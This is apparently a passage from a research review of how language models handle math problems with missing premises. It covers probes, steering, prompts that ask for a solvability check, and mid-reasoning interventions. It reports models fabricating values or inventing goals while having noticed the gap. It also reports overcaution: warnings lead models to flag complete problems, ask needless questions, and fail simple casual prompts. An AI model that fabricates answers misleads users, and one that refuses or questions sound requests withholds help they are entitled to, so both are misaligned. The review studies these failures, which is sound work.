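The probe can also draw on whatever the model has written so far. By the end of a trace on an unanswerable problem, the model has often stated that information is missing. Fan and colleagues' word counts show that such traces also often contain "perhaps" and "alternatively". A probe could score well by detecting this language, and a simple classifier that read only the text might do equally well. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with such a classifier.

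### Interrupting the trace

They also tested for awareness without a probe. They cut failed traces off partway and made the model commit to an answer. If a trace had run to the token limit, they cut it at the word "wait". Traces that ended in a fabricated answer were usually shorter, so they cut those at paragraph breaks.

The model could reply "I don't know" when stopped in more than half of the traces that had never finished. It also did so in a notable share of the traces that had ended in fabrication, and larger models did so more often. Because such a short reply could come up by chance, Liu and colleagues also had the model explain at each stop why the question was unanswerable. A high percentage of the explanations were correct for both kinds of failure.

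Asking for an explanation reveals that the question is unanswerable. A correct reply shows that the model can find a defect it has been told about, which is a weaker ability than noticing one unprompted. Interrupting the model's reasoning to ask for an answer is a fairer test, but a long trace can be interrupted at many points, which gives the model many chances to reply "I don't know". The researchers don't report how often the same interruptions produce that reply on answerable problems, where the model might give it because its calculation is unfinished. Some false alarms probably occur, because accuracy on answerable SUM problems fell by 0.7 to 6 points when the researchers used these replies to trigger an intervention.

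To explain why the models don't act on what they seem to recognize, Liu and colleagues measured their confidence in "I don't know" at each stop:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pₜ is the probability of the most likely token at step t of the answer. Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a confidence of 0.82. In traces that ended in fabrication or ran out of tokens, "I don't know" came up at fewer of the stopping points and with lower confidence than in traces that ended in abstention.

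The probe often crossed its threshold before the model would have abstained. On SUM, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would have replied "I don't know" to only 24.5% of the problems at that point, and Qwen3-8B to 48.3%. Liu and colleagues infer that the tendency to abstain is present but too weak to end the reasoning. The data also fit a simpler explanation. A trace that is heading for abstention will lean toward it halfway through, so the confidence scores may just be an early measurement of the final decision. Intervening when the probe crosses its threshold is a stronger test, and Liu and colleagues also did this by inserting a warning into the trace.

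### Separate directions for solvability and for stating it

A model that detects a defect in a problem but answers anyway might represent the defect in its hidden states separately from whether it will mention it. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for this separation by training two linear probes on the same hidden states. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether the problem is solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicts whether the model treats it as solvable or concludes that it is not.

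The problems come from ReliableMath, which has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants. Some variants lack essential information and others contain a contradiction, and the results combine the two. Each trace contributes 20 evenly spaced tokens. The knowledge label comes from the dataset, and the verbalization label comes from another model, Llama 3.3 70B, which reads the trace. On 100 traces, Llama's labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators (a kappa of 0.94 with each).

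A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and its score depends on how far a hidden state lies along that direction. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. For the reasoning models, marked with an asterisk, the table covers only the text written after the reasoning trace.

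| Model | Cosine similarity | Knowledge, AUROC | Verbalization, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.255 | 0.655 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* | 0.349 | 0.728 | 0.902 |
| Gemma-4-31B-Instruct | 0.380 | 0.814 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.473 | 0.790 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking* | 0.504 | 0.872 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking* | 0.609 | 0.851 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.647 | 0.824 | 0.850 |

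One problem asks how many license plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, but adds that the two letters must be the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170. The knowledge probe scored the response +0.72 (unsolvable), while the verbalization probe scored it −2.59 (solvable).

The two directions overlap but are clearly different. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that answerability probes trained with different random seeds came out very similar, so training noise probably doesn't explain the difference. But two probes trained on different labels will usually have different directions, so the difference alone doesn't show that the model keeps knowledge and expression separate.

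Xiros and colleagues also found that, on unsolvable problems, the probes' scores were more closely correlated when the model abstained than when it fabricated (0.68 against 0.46 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking). The verbalization score differed more between abstentions and fabrications than the knowledge score did. They conclude that fabrication mainly involves a change in what the model expresses, while its knowledge stays about the same.

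They then tried two hints in the prompt. The milder one allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, and the stronger one added that the problem was very likely unsolvable. Under the stronger hint, only the verbalization reading flipped on 55.2% of the unsolvable problems for Gemma-4-31B, only the knowledge reading flipped on 8.4%, and both flipped on 6.7%. The other models showed the same pattern, although for Llama-3.1-8B under the milder hint the difference was too small to be reliable.

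The choice of labels could produce much of this pattern. Every unsolvable problem has the same knowledge label, whatever the prompt and whether the model abstains or fabricates, while the verbalization label depends on which of the two the model does. Training therefore pushes the verbalization probe to track the model's behavior and the knowledge probe to ignore it. If the wording of the altered problems distinguished them from solvable ones, the same results could appear in a model with no grasp of solvability.

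The knowledge readings are also less stable than the rate of knowledge-only flips suggests. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking under the stronger hint, the knowledge reading flipped alone on 8.2% of problems and together with the verbalization reading on another 20.0%, so it changed on 28.2% of problems even though the problems themselves stayed the same.

In the reasoning models, the knowledge probe performed about equally well throughout the trace. The verbalization probe started out worse but improved and overtook it partway through. The knowledge probe's steady performance seems to conflict with the rising accuracy that Liu and colleagues found, but their averaging over all earlier tokens could explain the difference. A signal present from the start is equally consistent with the model detecting the defect on first reading and with the probe responding to the problem's wording.

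### Steering along the two directions

Unlike reading hidden states, changing them can show whether a direction influences the response. Xiros and colleagues steered four models by altering the hidden state h at each token:

h′ = h + m · α · w

Here w is the direction, scaled to length 1, α is the average size of the hidden states at that layer, and m sets the strength. The experiment tested the knowledge direction, the verbalization direction and a combination of the two on 280 solvable and 280 unsolvable problems.

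Steering at every token with high strength along the verbalization or combined direction raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's abstention rate on solvable problems from about 1% to between 60% and 80%. The researchers then added a gate that applied steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe's output was above 0.5. With the gate, abstention rose on unsolvable problems and stayed low on solvable ones. The combined direction worked best for this model, and the knowledge direction alone worked best for Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

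In Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering moved the hidden states as intended but had no effect on the responses. Abstention stayed at its usual rate at every steering strength, with or without the gate. The knowledge probe for Gemma had an AUROC of 0.814, about the same as for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, so a good probe score did not predict whether steering would work.

All four steered models are instruction-tuned, so these experiments don't show whether either direction affects abstention in a reasoning model. Xiros and colleagues also don't compare their directions with random directions of the same size. Strong enough steering in almost any direction can disrupt a model, and that disruption might show up as abstention.

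### Reading a signal and using it

A model that could use its own warning signs might ask for help when its reasoning is going wrong. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) tested this idea on ordinary, answerable math problems. A "student" model pauses to ask a "teacher" model about a step, then uses the reply to rewrite that step. In most runs the same model was both student and teacher, so the reply contained no new facts. The models were Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3-7B-Think.

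The probe is a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. Before the teacher replies, it uses the hidden states of the last token before the question and the last token after it to predict how often the model will reach the right answer. The predictions were better than chance but not strong. The main text gives Brier scores (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.121 to 0.157 for the Qwen3 models, while the appendix gives 0.195 to 0.209. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The appendix also gives rank correlations between predicted and actual success of only about 0.2 to 0.4.

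In the most selective version, the student asked a question only if a separate model had rated the step as weak and the probe predicted a poor outcome. This happened on 539 problems, 277 of which the models had originally got wrong. Asking raised accuracy on those 277 and lowered it on the other 262. The models gained about 21 correct answers and lost about 19, a net improvement of 0.22 percentage points.

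Asking a question cut accuracy by 13.8 points on problems the models had solved in all five original attempts. Luo and colleagues suggest that the request for a question implies doubt, which the model treats as criticism of its work. The result is only weak evidence about asking a user for a missing number, because the user's reply would supply that number.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also found that a model's errors were easier to read than to fix. For Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe predicted whether a complete solution was wrong with an AUROC of 0.95. From the first step alone it reached 0.79, while a classifier based on the words in that step reached 0.59. They then tried four ways of using the signal to improve accuracy:

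- Steering away from the error direction gained at most 4 points and at one strength lost 6.
- Picking the solution with the lowest error score out of several did worse than a majority vote.
- Having the model revise solutions that the probe had flagged brought no gain.
- Copying hidden states from correct solutions into new ones lowered accuracy in most settings, in one case to zero.

Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal". Changing hidden states may work better for missing premises, because the model only has to stop and say what is missing, whereas to correct a wrong solution it has to find the right answer. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) used questions about a passage of text and chose a direction by how much adding it to the hidden states increased abstention. At sufficient strength, it made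 the model abstain in 96% of cases. So some directions control abstention, though this one comes from instruction-tuned models reading passages.

### What else a probe might detect

A model calculates its hidden states from the text in its context, so they contain no information that isn't in that text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use this fact in a proof about the limits of probes in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. An accurate probe shows that the model has put some information into a form that a simple classifier can read, but not which feature of the text the classifier relies on.

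Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that a probe's high accuracy can be misleading. Their probe identified with 100% accuracy whether Qwen3-14B was working on a deductive, inductive or abductive task, but each kind of task came from a different dataset. After they removed everything that the dataset's name, the number of answer options and the response length could predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. This also removed any signal of the kind of reasoning, because it coincided exactly with the dataset, so the design cannot show which of the two the probe detected.

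Answerability datasets have a similar flaw. SUM, UMWP and ReliableMath combine ordinary answerable problems with problems that were altered to make them unanswerable. Altered text may be shorter, vaguer or more awkward, and a probe could learn those traits. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) found a related problem in question answering, where models could easily predict from the question alone whether a document answered it.

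Difficulty is another possible shortcut, since models hesitate over hard problems as well as defective ones. Subhnil and colleagues checked for this carefully in a study of wrong answers to hard, solvable problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best text-based method by 0.05 AUROC to count as using information in the hidden states. Their main probe reached 0.81. A classifier using eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, so the probe missed the 0.05 margin. The probe's score dropped to 0.73 and 0.72 after they adjusted for difficulty, trace length and three other variables.

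The same probe missed most of the failures in which one step had ruled out a correct answer. The researchers identified these traces by sampling many continuations from points along each trace. For the larger model, the probe rated 81% of them as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that could still have reached a correct answer from every point tested. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. No single probe located the step that ruled out a correct answer more accurately than a rule that guessed its position from the length of the trace.

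These results show that a probe's output depends partly on its training, and that simple text features can account for most of a good score. However, they are about detecting wrong answers, and missing premises may be easier to detect.

### Controls that would settle the matter

Liu and colleagues tested their probes on new problems and on a second dataset, and Xiros and colleagues used held-out problems and steering. Neither study reports comparing its probes with a text-only classifier or adjusting for problem difficulty. Neither trained probes on one kind of alteration, such as deleted values, and tested them on another, such as vague values. Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Their probe still distinguished right from wrong solutions in several instruction-tuned models, but not in their one reasoning model, for which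 only 14 problems had both kinds of solution.

The most direct control for editing would be to delete a number from both problems in each pair, choosing one that the answer depends on in only one of the two. Ouyang's food-price generator could produce such pairs, since deleting a sentence only matters if it lies on the chain leading to the price the problem asks for. A probe that still distinguished the two versions could not be relying on signs of editing.

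Researchers could also test a probe on only the part of the trace before the model first mentions that something is missing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) ran an equivalent test for right and wrong answers, keeping only responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.758 on 412 such responses, although only 45 of them were wrong and 15 had stated an answer that the filter missed. For missing premises, a fair comparison would give the same part of the trace to a capable language model, because a simple word count could miss doubts that a reader would notice.

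A probe that passed these tests would show that a model's hidden states represent the missing premise itself. Researchers would still need to show that this information affects whether the model abstains, by steering reasoning models along the probe's direction and along random directions of equal size. Sahoo and colleagues ran that comparison for their three kinds of reasoning, and steering along the chosen direction did not work significantly better than steering along random ones.

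## Tests of prompts that ask for a solvability check first

Steering requires access to a model's hidden states, which users of commercial models don't have. Anyone can change the instructions, though, and several studies have tested whether a few added sentences are enough to prevent fabrication. The instructions take four forms:

- Permission: the prompt says that the model may reply "I don't know", call the problem unanswerable or ask a question.
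- An order to verify: the prompt tells the model to check that it has every necessary premise before it starts solving.
- A screening call: the model first judges whether the problem is answerable, and only problems that pass go to a separate solving call.
- Backward reasoning: the model starts from the quantity the problem asks for, lists what it needs to calculate that quantity, and looks for each item in the text.

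### Permission to abstain or ask

The prompt in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* allowed models to answer "I don't know", but the three models tested abstained on only 17% to 47% of the altered competition problems. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such permission helps by giving five reasoning models the same problems with and without it.

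The CRITIC-math test set comes from MATH 500 and the easier part of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1 split each problem into a goal, premises and background, then rewrote it without the goal or without one premise. This produced 823 problems with a missing premise and 488 with a missing goal. Three PhD students reviewed about a tenth of them, and their judgments matched R1's in 95% of cases.

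One prompt contained only the problem. The other also told the model to ask for any information it needed, starting with the words "Clarification Question", and to answer if it needed none. The table shows how often each model asked a question when a premise was missing.

| Model | MATH 500, problem only | MATH 500, permission to ask | Omni-MATH, problem only | Omni-MATH, permission to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
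| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.1% | 48.7% | 18.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 21.6% | 51.6% | 27.7% | 46.7% |
| o3-mini | 27.4% | 50.7% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 34.2% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 53.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 33.7% | 53.4% | 23.5% | 50.3% |

On average, permission raised the rate from about 25% to about 50%. A language model judged the responses to the bare problems, while the others were scored by searching for the word "clarification". That difference in scoring could account for a few points, but the rate rose by at least 19 points for every model on both problem sets.

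The judge approved 86% to 95% of the models' questions about missing premises. Some models also asked much sooner when given permission to ask. When DeepSeek-R1 received only the problem and asked a question, its MATH 500 traces were 2.35 times as long as on complete problems. With permission, the ratio fell to 0.61. For Qwen3-Plus, it fell from 1.81 to 0.40.

Huang and colleagues also examined the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus that ended without a question, and found three ways of failing:

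- Filling the gap: when a premise was missing, about 75% of these traces tried out possible values or guessed what the problem meant. The traces also grew longer.
- Noticing and answering anyway: about 20% of the traces recognized the need to ask. One stated that the best approach was to request more details and drafted a question, but the response then gave a final answer.
- Inventing a goal: when the goal was missing, more than 90% of the traces made one up. Told only that a hexagon divides into six triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches, DeepSeek-R1 calculated the perimeter of the hexagon.

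They conclude from this that the models usually notice the missing information but can't ask for it. The evidence for that is weak, because the judge already knew what was missing, and trying out readings of a problem is different from recognizing that it has no answer. Some of the failures may also be mislabeled. In one example, a part of Athens has 5 upper-class and 10 lower-class soldiers, a battle demands 4 upper-class soldiers, and the question is how many different battalions can go. DeepSeek-R1 considered choosing 4 of the 5 upper-class soldiers, which gives 5 battalions and is a reasonable answer to the problem as written.

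Permission to say that a question can't be answered had a larger effect on easier questions. For *DNR Bench*, Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues (2025) wrote 150 trick prompts, 50 of which lack the information needed for an answer. One describes a lakeside concert, includes some irrelevant arithmetic, and asks for the color of the stage curtains. They added an instruction that tells the model to say so if a question is unanswerable, unsolvable or incorrect, or if the prompt asks nothing.

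With a limit of 1,000 tokens, this instruction raised GPT-4o's score on the 50 unanswerable questions from 42% to 98%. Claude 3.7 with thinking enabled rose from 12% to 82%, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B from 6% to 62%. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to only 20%, and o3-mini at high effort from 0% to only 2%. The token limit probably explains much of these two models' low scores, since both outperformed GPT-4o on average across the whole benchmark when they had the instruction and no limit.

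Adding a sentence that told the models to avoid excessive reasoning changed scores on the unanswerable questions by no more than 6 points in either direction. Allowing models to call a problem defective could greatly shorten their responses. In one problem, a recipe splits 80 mL of milk equally between frosting and glaze but uses 70 mL in the frosting. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B identified the contradiction early but still wrote more than 29,000 tokens. When told it could call the problem defective, it gave a correct response within 2,760 tokens.

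### Orders to verify the premises

Two of the training studies include prompt-only baselines that tell the model to check the problem before solving it. Gu and colleagues told their models to verify that the problem gave all the necessary information, to say explicitly if anything was missing or ambiguous, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible. Qiu and colleagues warned their models that a problem might lack premises and required them to assess solvability first.

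| Study and measure | Model | Without the check | With the check | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, abstention | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 52.7% | 2,606 | 715 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 65.8% | 2,839 | 960 |
| Qiu and colleagues, problems identified as incomplete | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 4.6% | 45.7% | 810 | 579 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 81.5% | 887 | 635 |
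| | Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% | 79.2% | 1,668 | 1,112 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% | 88.9% | 1,271 | 744 |

The first two rows show averages over math, history, science and medicine questions, and the others cover shortened GSM8K problems. The two measures differ, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

In Gu and colleagues' results, the prompt worked mainly by making the models more likely to abstain after a detection. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's detection rate rose only from 45.3% to 56.5%, but the share of detections that led to abstention rose from 41.1% to 93.3%. Multiplying these two rates gives the abstention rate, so the effect of each can be estimated separately. The change in detection alone would have raised abstention from 18.6% to about 23%, while the change in how often detection led to abstention would have raised it to about 42%. For the Qwen model, which started at 21.1%, the corresponding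 figures are 29% and 48%.

Telling the models to verify solvability first shrank the gap between how often they detected missing information and how often they abstained, from 26.7 to 3.8 points in one model and from 31.8 to 7.0 in the other. In most of the remaining failures, the model never noticed that anything was missing, so a prompt has to improve the check to prevent them.

Qiu and colleagues' baselines are less clear. They describe the base condition as having no warning about missing premises, but the prompt in their appendix, which they say stayed the same in training and testing, already includes an instruction to write "insufficient information" when information is missing. The low starting figures may come from models that already had permission to abstain, in which case the improvement would show how much an instruction to check solvability adds to that permission.

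The check also didn't help every model on every set. Qwen3-1.7B identified 90.5% of the MetaMATH problems as incomplete without the prompt, but only 86.1% with it.

### Screening the problem in a separate call

A model that checks and solves a problem in the same response can drift from one task into the other. Screening makes the check a separate step. If software withholds every problem that the screen rejects, the model never attempts those problems, so only the accuracy of the screen's verdict matters.

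Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *HalluClean*, built such a screen as part of a broader system for finding unsupported content in text. For math, it uses three calls:

1. The model receives the problem, with the task of determining whether it is unanswerable, and writes a plan for doing so.
2. It receives the problem and the plan, and carries out the plan step by step.
3. It receives the problem and the resulting analysis, and gives a yes-or-no verdict.

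On problems from UMWP, this raised GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 score from 50.9% to 80.3% compared with asking for the verdict directly. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 55.6% to 89.1%, not far below the 93% that Sun and colleagues' volunteers averaged on a sample of UMWP. Llama-3-70B rose only from 83.4% to 85.6%, because it already did well when asked directly.

Zhao and Zhang also tested the parts of the prompt separately on GPT-3.5-turbo. Adding a description of the task left the model's score on math problems unchanged at 50.3%, and all of the gain came from the planning and reasoning steps. So a model may need to work through the check, not just be told what to look for.

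A model can correctly judge a problem unsolvable but misidentify what is wrong with it. The system's final stage scored only 45.0% with GPT-3.5-turbo and 41.0% with DeepSeek-V3 on naming the right kind of defect. In this stage, the model must also rewrite the input to remove the defect. When a premise is missing, the easiest rewrite is to invent the number, so a system meant to prevent fabrication should stop after the solvability check and ask the user for the missing value.

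### Working backwards from the goal

HalluClean lets the model devise its own plan. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models*, prescribe one instead. Their method looks for the smallest set M of extra premises for which

A ∪ M ⊢ G

where A is the information the problem gives, G is the goal, and ⊢ means that the left side is enough to derive the right. If M is empty, the problem is complete. For the pizza problem, the steps would go like this:

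1. Goal: find the number of slices left, L.
2. Requirements: L is the whole pizza minus three portions, so the model needs the total number of slices N and the portions of Bill, Mark and Jenny.
3. Availability: the model marks each requirement as available, derivable or missing. Jenny's 2 slices are available. Bill's portion is N/3 and Mark's is N/4, so both depend on N. The text doesn't give N, and Jenny's 2 slices don't determine it because the text doesn't say what fraction of the pizza they are.
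4. Verdict: the problem is incomplete, and N is missing.

The "derivable" label matters because a check that looked only for stated numbers would wrongly reject some solvable problems. For example, if the text gave Bill's slice count, the model could derive N from it. Liu, Gu and colleagues report this kind of error in proportion problems, where the model flagged values it could have worked out.

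The tests used 105 GSM8K problems, 52 of them incomplete, and 101 MATH 500 problems, 39 of them incomplete. The table gives the share of each kind that the models classified correctly.

| Model and problem set | Incomplete, ordinary reasoning | Incomplete, backward | Complete, ordinary reasoning | Complete, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 90.4% | 94.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5, MATH 500 | 61.5% | 76.9% | 93.5% | 98.4% |
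| DeepSeek-V3, GSM8K | 84.6% | 92.3% | 77.4% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, MATH 500 | 60.5% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GSM8K | 30.8% | 82.7% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MATH 500 | 20.5% | 59.0% | 80.6% | 75.8% |

GPT-5 is the newest model tested in any of these prompting studies. With the method, it correctly handles two more of the 52 incomplete problems from GSM8K and six more of the 39 from MATH 500, but these sets are too small to measure the gain precisely. The method also uses about 2.3 times as many tokens as ordinary step-by-step reasoning and takes 1.8 times as long.

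It isn't clear that working backwards causes the improvement. Liu, Gu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on the MATH 500 problems, removing one component at a time. Removing only the step that lists the requirements lowered detection from 59.0% to 51.3%. Removing only the step that restates the problem, which has nothing to do with direction, lowered it more, to 43.6%. HalluClean produced a large gain with the same model without telling it to work backwards, which also suggests that careful intermediate steps account for much of the effect.

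The method is more likely to go wrong on long problems. The paper's appendix gives (1 − α)(1 − β) as an upper bound on the probability of a false alarm, where α is the model's accuracy in listing requirements and β its accuracy in checking them. If both are 95%, the bound is 0.25%. But one mistaken check is enough to reject a complete problem. With five requirements and independent checks that are each right 95% of the time, the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The researchers found that the method sometimes failed on problems with many layers of requirements.

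### Why the gains differ

A prompt to check for missing premises tests something different from a general request to express uncertainty. A model that has assumed that a pizza has 12 slices can be confident in every later step because the arithmetic is correct, so an instruction to admit doubt may have no effect. An instruction to check for missing premises directs the model to the assumption itself. Gu and colleagues give the example of a geometry question that omits how its points are chosen. Their untrained model assumed a standard set-up and continued with little uncertainty about its next words.

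The studies also use different tasks. HalluClean and the backward method require a verdict on the problem, so a model can succeed without having to resist solving it. Huang and colleagues' models had to choose between asking a question and solving the problem, and their problems were harder than those in Qiu and colleagues' grade-school set. In CRITIC-math, the models asked questions less often when the original problems were harder.

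People who leave out a premise usually don't realize it, so they seldom warn the model. Huang and colleagues asked several models how many 60 cm tiles a living room 6 meters long would need, without mentioning that the question might be incomplete. OpenAI's o3-mini asked for the width. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 answered 10, enough for a single row, and Qwen3 assumed a square room and answered 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated totals for two possible widths and asked for the real one. For everyday questions like this, the 25% rate from the bare problems is a better guide than the 50% rate with permission.

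### The cost on answerable problems

A developer could add the warning to every conversation automatically, but it would also apply to complete problems. On those, Gu and colleagues' prompt caused few refusals. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B still answered 99.6% of them and the Qwen model 98.8%, compared with 100% before. Their accuracy fell more, from 91.8% to 89.1% and from 97.5% to 94.0%, respectively. The prompt also included an instruction to use as few tokens as possible, and responses to complete problems became much shorter, so the drop in accuracy may come from shortened solutions and have little to do with the solvability check.

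Qiu and colleagues don't report a separate over-refusal rate for their prompted models, but another of their tests allows an estimate. On an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, the two untrained Qwen2.5 models flagged 41.9% and 75.6% of the incomplete ones. These figures are close to the prompted rows in the table above, so the models probably had the warning. About 95% and 97% of their flags were correct, so they wrongly flagged only 2% to 3% of the complete problems.

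In CRITIC-math, permission to ask questions led the five models to ask more needless ones, and the increase in percentage points was larger on harder problems. Given only the problem, the models asked needless questions on an average of 0.2% of the complete MATH 500 problems and 3.2% of the complete Omni-MATH problems. With permission to ask, the averages rose to 0.8% and 6.4%.

Even small rates of needless questions add up when most problems are complete. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 problems lack a premise. At the Omni-MATH rates, permission to ask would raise useful questions from about 5 to 10 and needless ones from about 31 to 63. At the MATH 500 rates, it would give about 10 useful questions and 8 needless ones. The test sets contain a far larger share of incomplete problems, so their overall accuracy figures overstate how worthwhile a warning would be in such a setting.

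A warning can also make models fail on requests that have nothing wrong with them. One group of prompts in DNR Bench describes a difficult research problem that a friend is working on and ends with a casual question such as "how's everything going on your end?" The model only has to answer the casual question. Without instructions, GPT-4o answered correctly in 84% of cases and Claude 3.7 in 80%. After Hashemi and colleagues added the warning about unanswerable problems and prompts that ask nothing, GPT-4o's score fell to 8% and Claude 3.7's to 4%.

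## Tests of stopping or redirecting the reasoning midway

Several groups have monitored the model while it reasons and intervened only when something suggested that a premise was missing, whereas a warning in the prompt applies to every problem, including complete ones. The software that runs the model can pause it, add text to its trace, or end the trace and ask for an answer. None of this requires further training.

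### A warning inserted into the trace

Liu and colleagues use the probes from their study of hidden states to decide when to intervene. The model starts with their usual prompt, which forbids added assumptions and permits "I don't know". The method then works like this:

1. Each time the model reaches a cue such as "wait", the software runs the probe and averages its outputs over the whole trace so far.
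2. If the average is below a threshold, the model carries on. The threshold is 0.6 on SUM and 0.5 on UMWP.
3. If the average exceeds the threshold, the software inserts a warning that the question may lack information. The warning forbids assumptions and orders the model to stop and output "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on a missing value, an undefined operation or an unspecified condition.
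4. The software can also end the reasoning early, so that the model gives a final answer instead of resuming its search.

The model can still answer after the warning if it finds nothing missing. The table shows percentage results without and with the method on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems from SUM, and 300 of each from UMWP.

| Model | SUM, abstention | SUM, accuracy | UMWP, abstention | UMWP, accuracy |
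|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 62.0 → 60.9 | 30.7 → 54.7 | 77.7 → 77.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 69.7 → 67.3 | 47.7 → 77.3 | 90.3 → 90.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 → 74.3 | 70.4 → 68.0 | 49.7 → 60.3 | 90.0 → 89.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 | 80.0 → 87.3 | 94.3 → 93.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 66.6 → 65.0 | 82.3 → 92.7 | 94.3 → 92.5 |

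Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points, or seven problems. On the unanswerable SUM problems, responses became 31% to 54% shorter.

Most of the extra abstentions came with a correct reason. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compared each stated reason with a reference explanation by GPT-4o. With the method, 84% to 88% of the abstentions on SUM had a correct reason, compared with 85% to 92% without it. So the models rarely abstained only because of the warning, although it did describe the kind of defect to look for.

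With the method, R1-Distill-Llama-8B still fabricated answers to 41.3% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to 39.7%. One likely reason is that the software runs the probe only at cues such as "wait", and short traces contain few of them. Without the method, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged only 539 tokens on these problems. A model that invents a value and goes straight on to calculate may finish before the probe first runs.

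### Stopping without a warning

Liu and colleagues also tested the warning and the early exit separately. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of unanswerable SUM problems for which the model fabricated an answer, followed by the percentage still unfinished at 10,000 tokens. The model abstained on the rest.

| Model | No intervention | Exit only | Warning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
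| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 / 55.3 | 33.4 / 40.5 | 18.3 / 38.4 | 15.7 / 23.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.0 / 53.9 | 35.2 / 21.3 | 16.2 / 34.2 | 14.8 / 11.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 25.0 / 38.0 | 35.2 / 17.9 | 20.1 / 16.6 | 15.9 / 9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6 / 36.3 | 30.3 / 10.6 | 13.7 / 12.7 | 12.4 / 12.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.9 / 27.8 | 23.9 / 13.0 | 11.9 / 14.4 | 9.5 / 12.3 |

In all five models, early exit alone reduced endless reasoning but increased fabrication. The fabrication rate rose from 27.8% to 33.4% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 16.6% to 30.3% for Qwen3-8B.

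The three outcomes add up to 100%, so any fall in the share of unfinished traces means a net rise in abstention and fabrication. For Qwen3-8B, unfinished traces fell by 25.7 percentage points, while abstention rose by 12.0 and fabrication by 13.7. Across the five models, fabrication accounted for 31% to 53% of the fall in unfinished traces. This can be worse for the user, because an endless trace is easier to recognize as a failure than a fabricated value.

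The UMWP results fit this explanation. Only 0.3% to 16.3% of the traces on unanswerable UMWP problems ran out of tokens to begin with, so early exit had few to convert. Early exit alone changed the fabrication rate by −2.3 to +4.7 points.

The way the answer is requested probably contributes to the guessing. Liu and colleagues get an answer partway through a trace by appending the words "Final Answer" and opening an answer box, and after half a calculation, a number is the natural thing to put in it. At the point where the probe crossed its threshold on SUM, R1-Distill-Llama-8B replied "I don't know" to 30.1% of the problems before the warning and 78.1% after it.

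The warning alone reduced both fabrication and endless reasoning in every model. It produced nearly all of the gain for Qwen3-8B, which abstained on 73.6% of the problems with the warning and 75.3% with both the warning and the exit. R1-Distill-Llama-8B often kept looping after the warning, so adding the exit raised its abstention rate from 43.3% to 60.9%.

On the answerable problems in SUM, early exit alone raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.8 points compared with no intervention. A developer who tested only answerable problems would miss the harm from early exit and conclude that it was safe.

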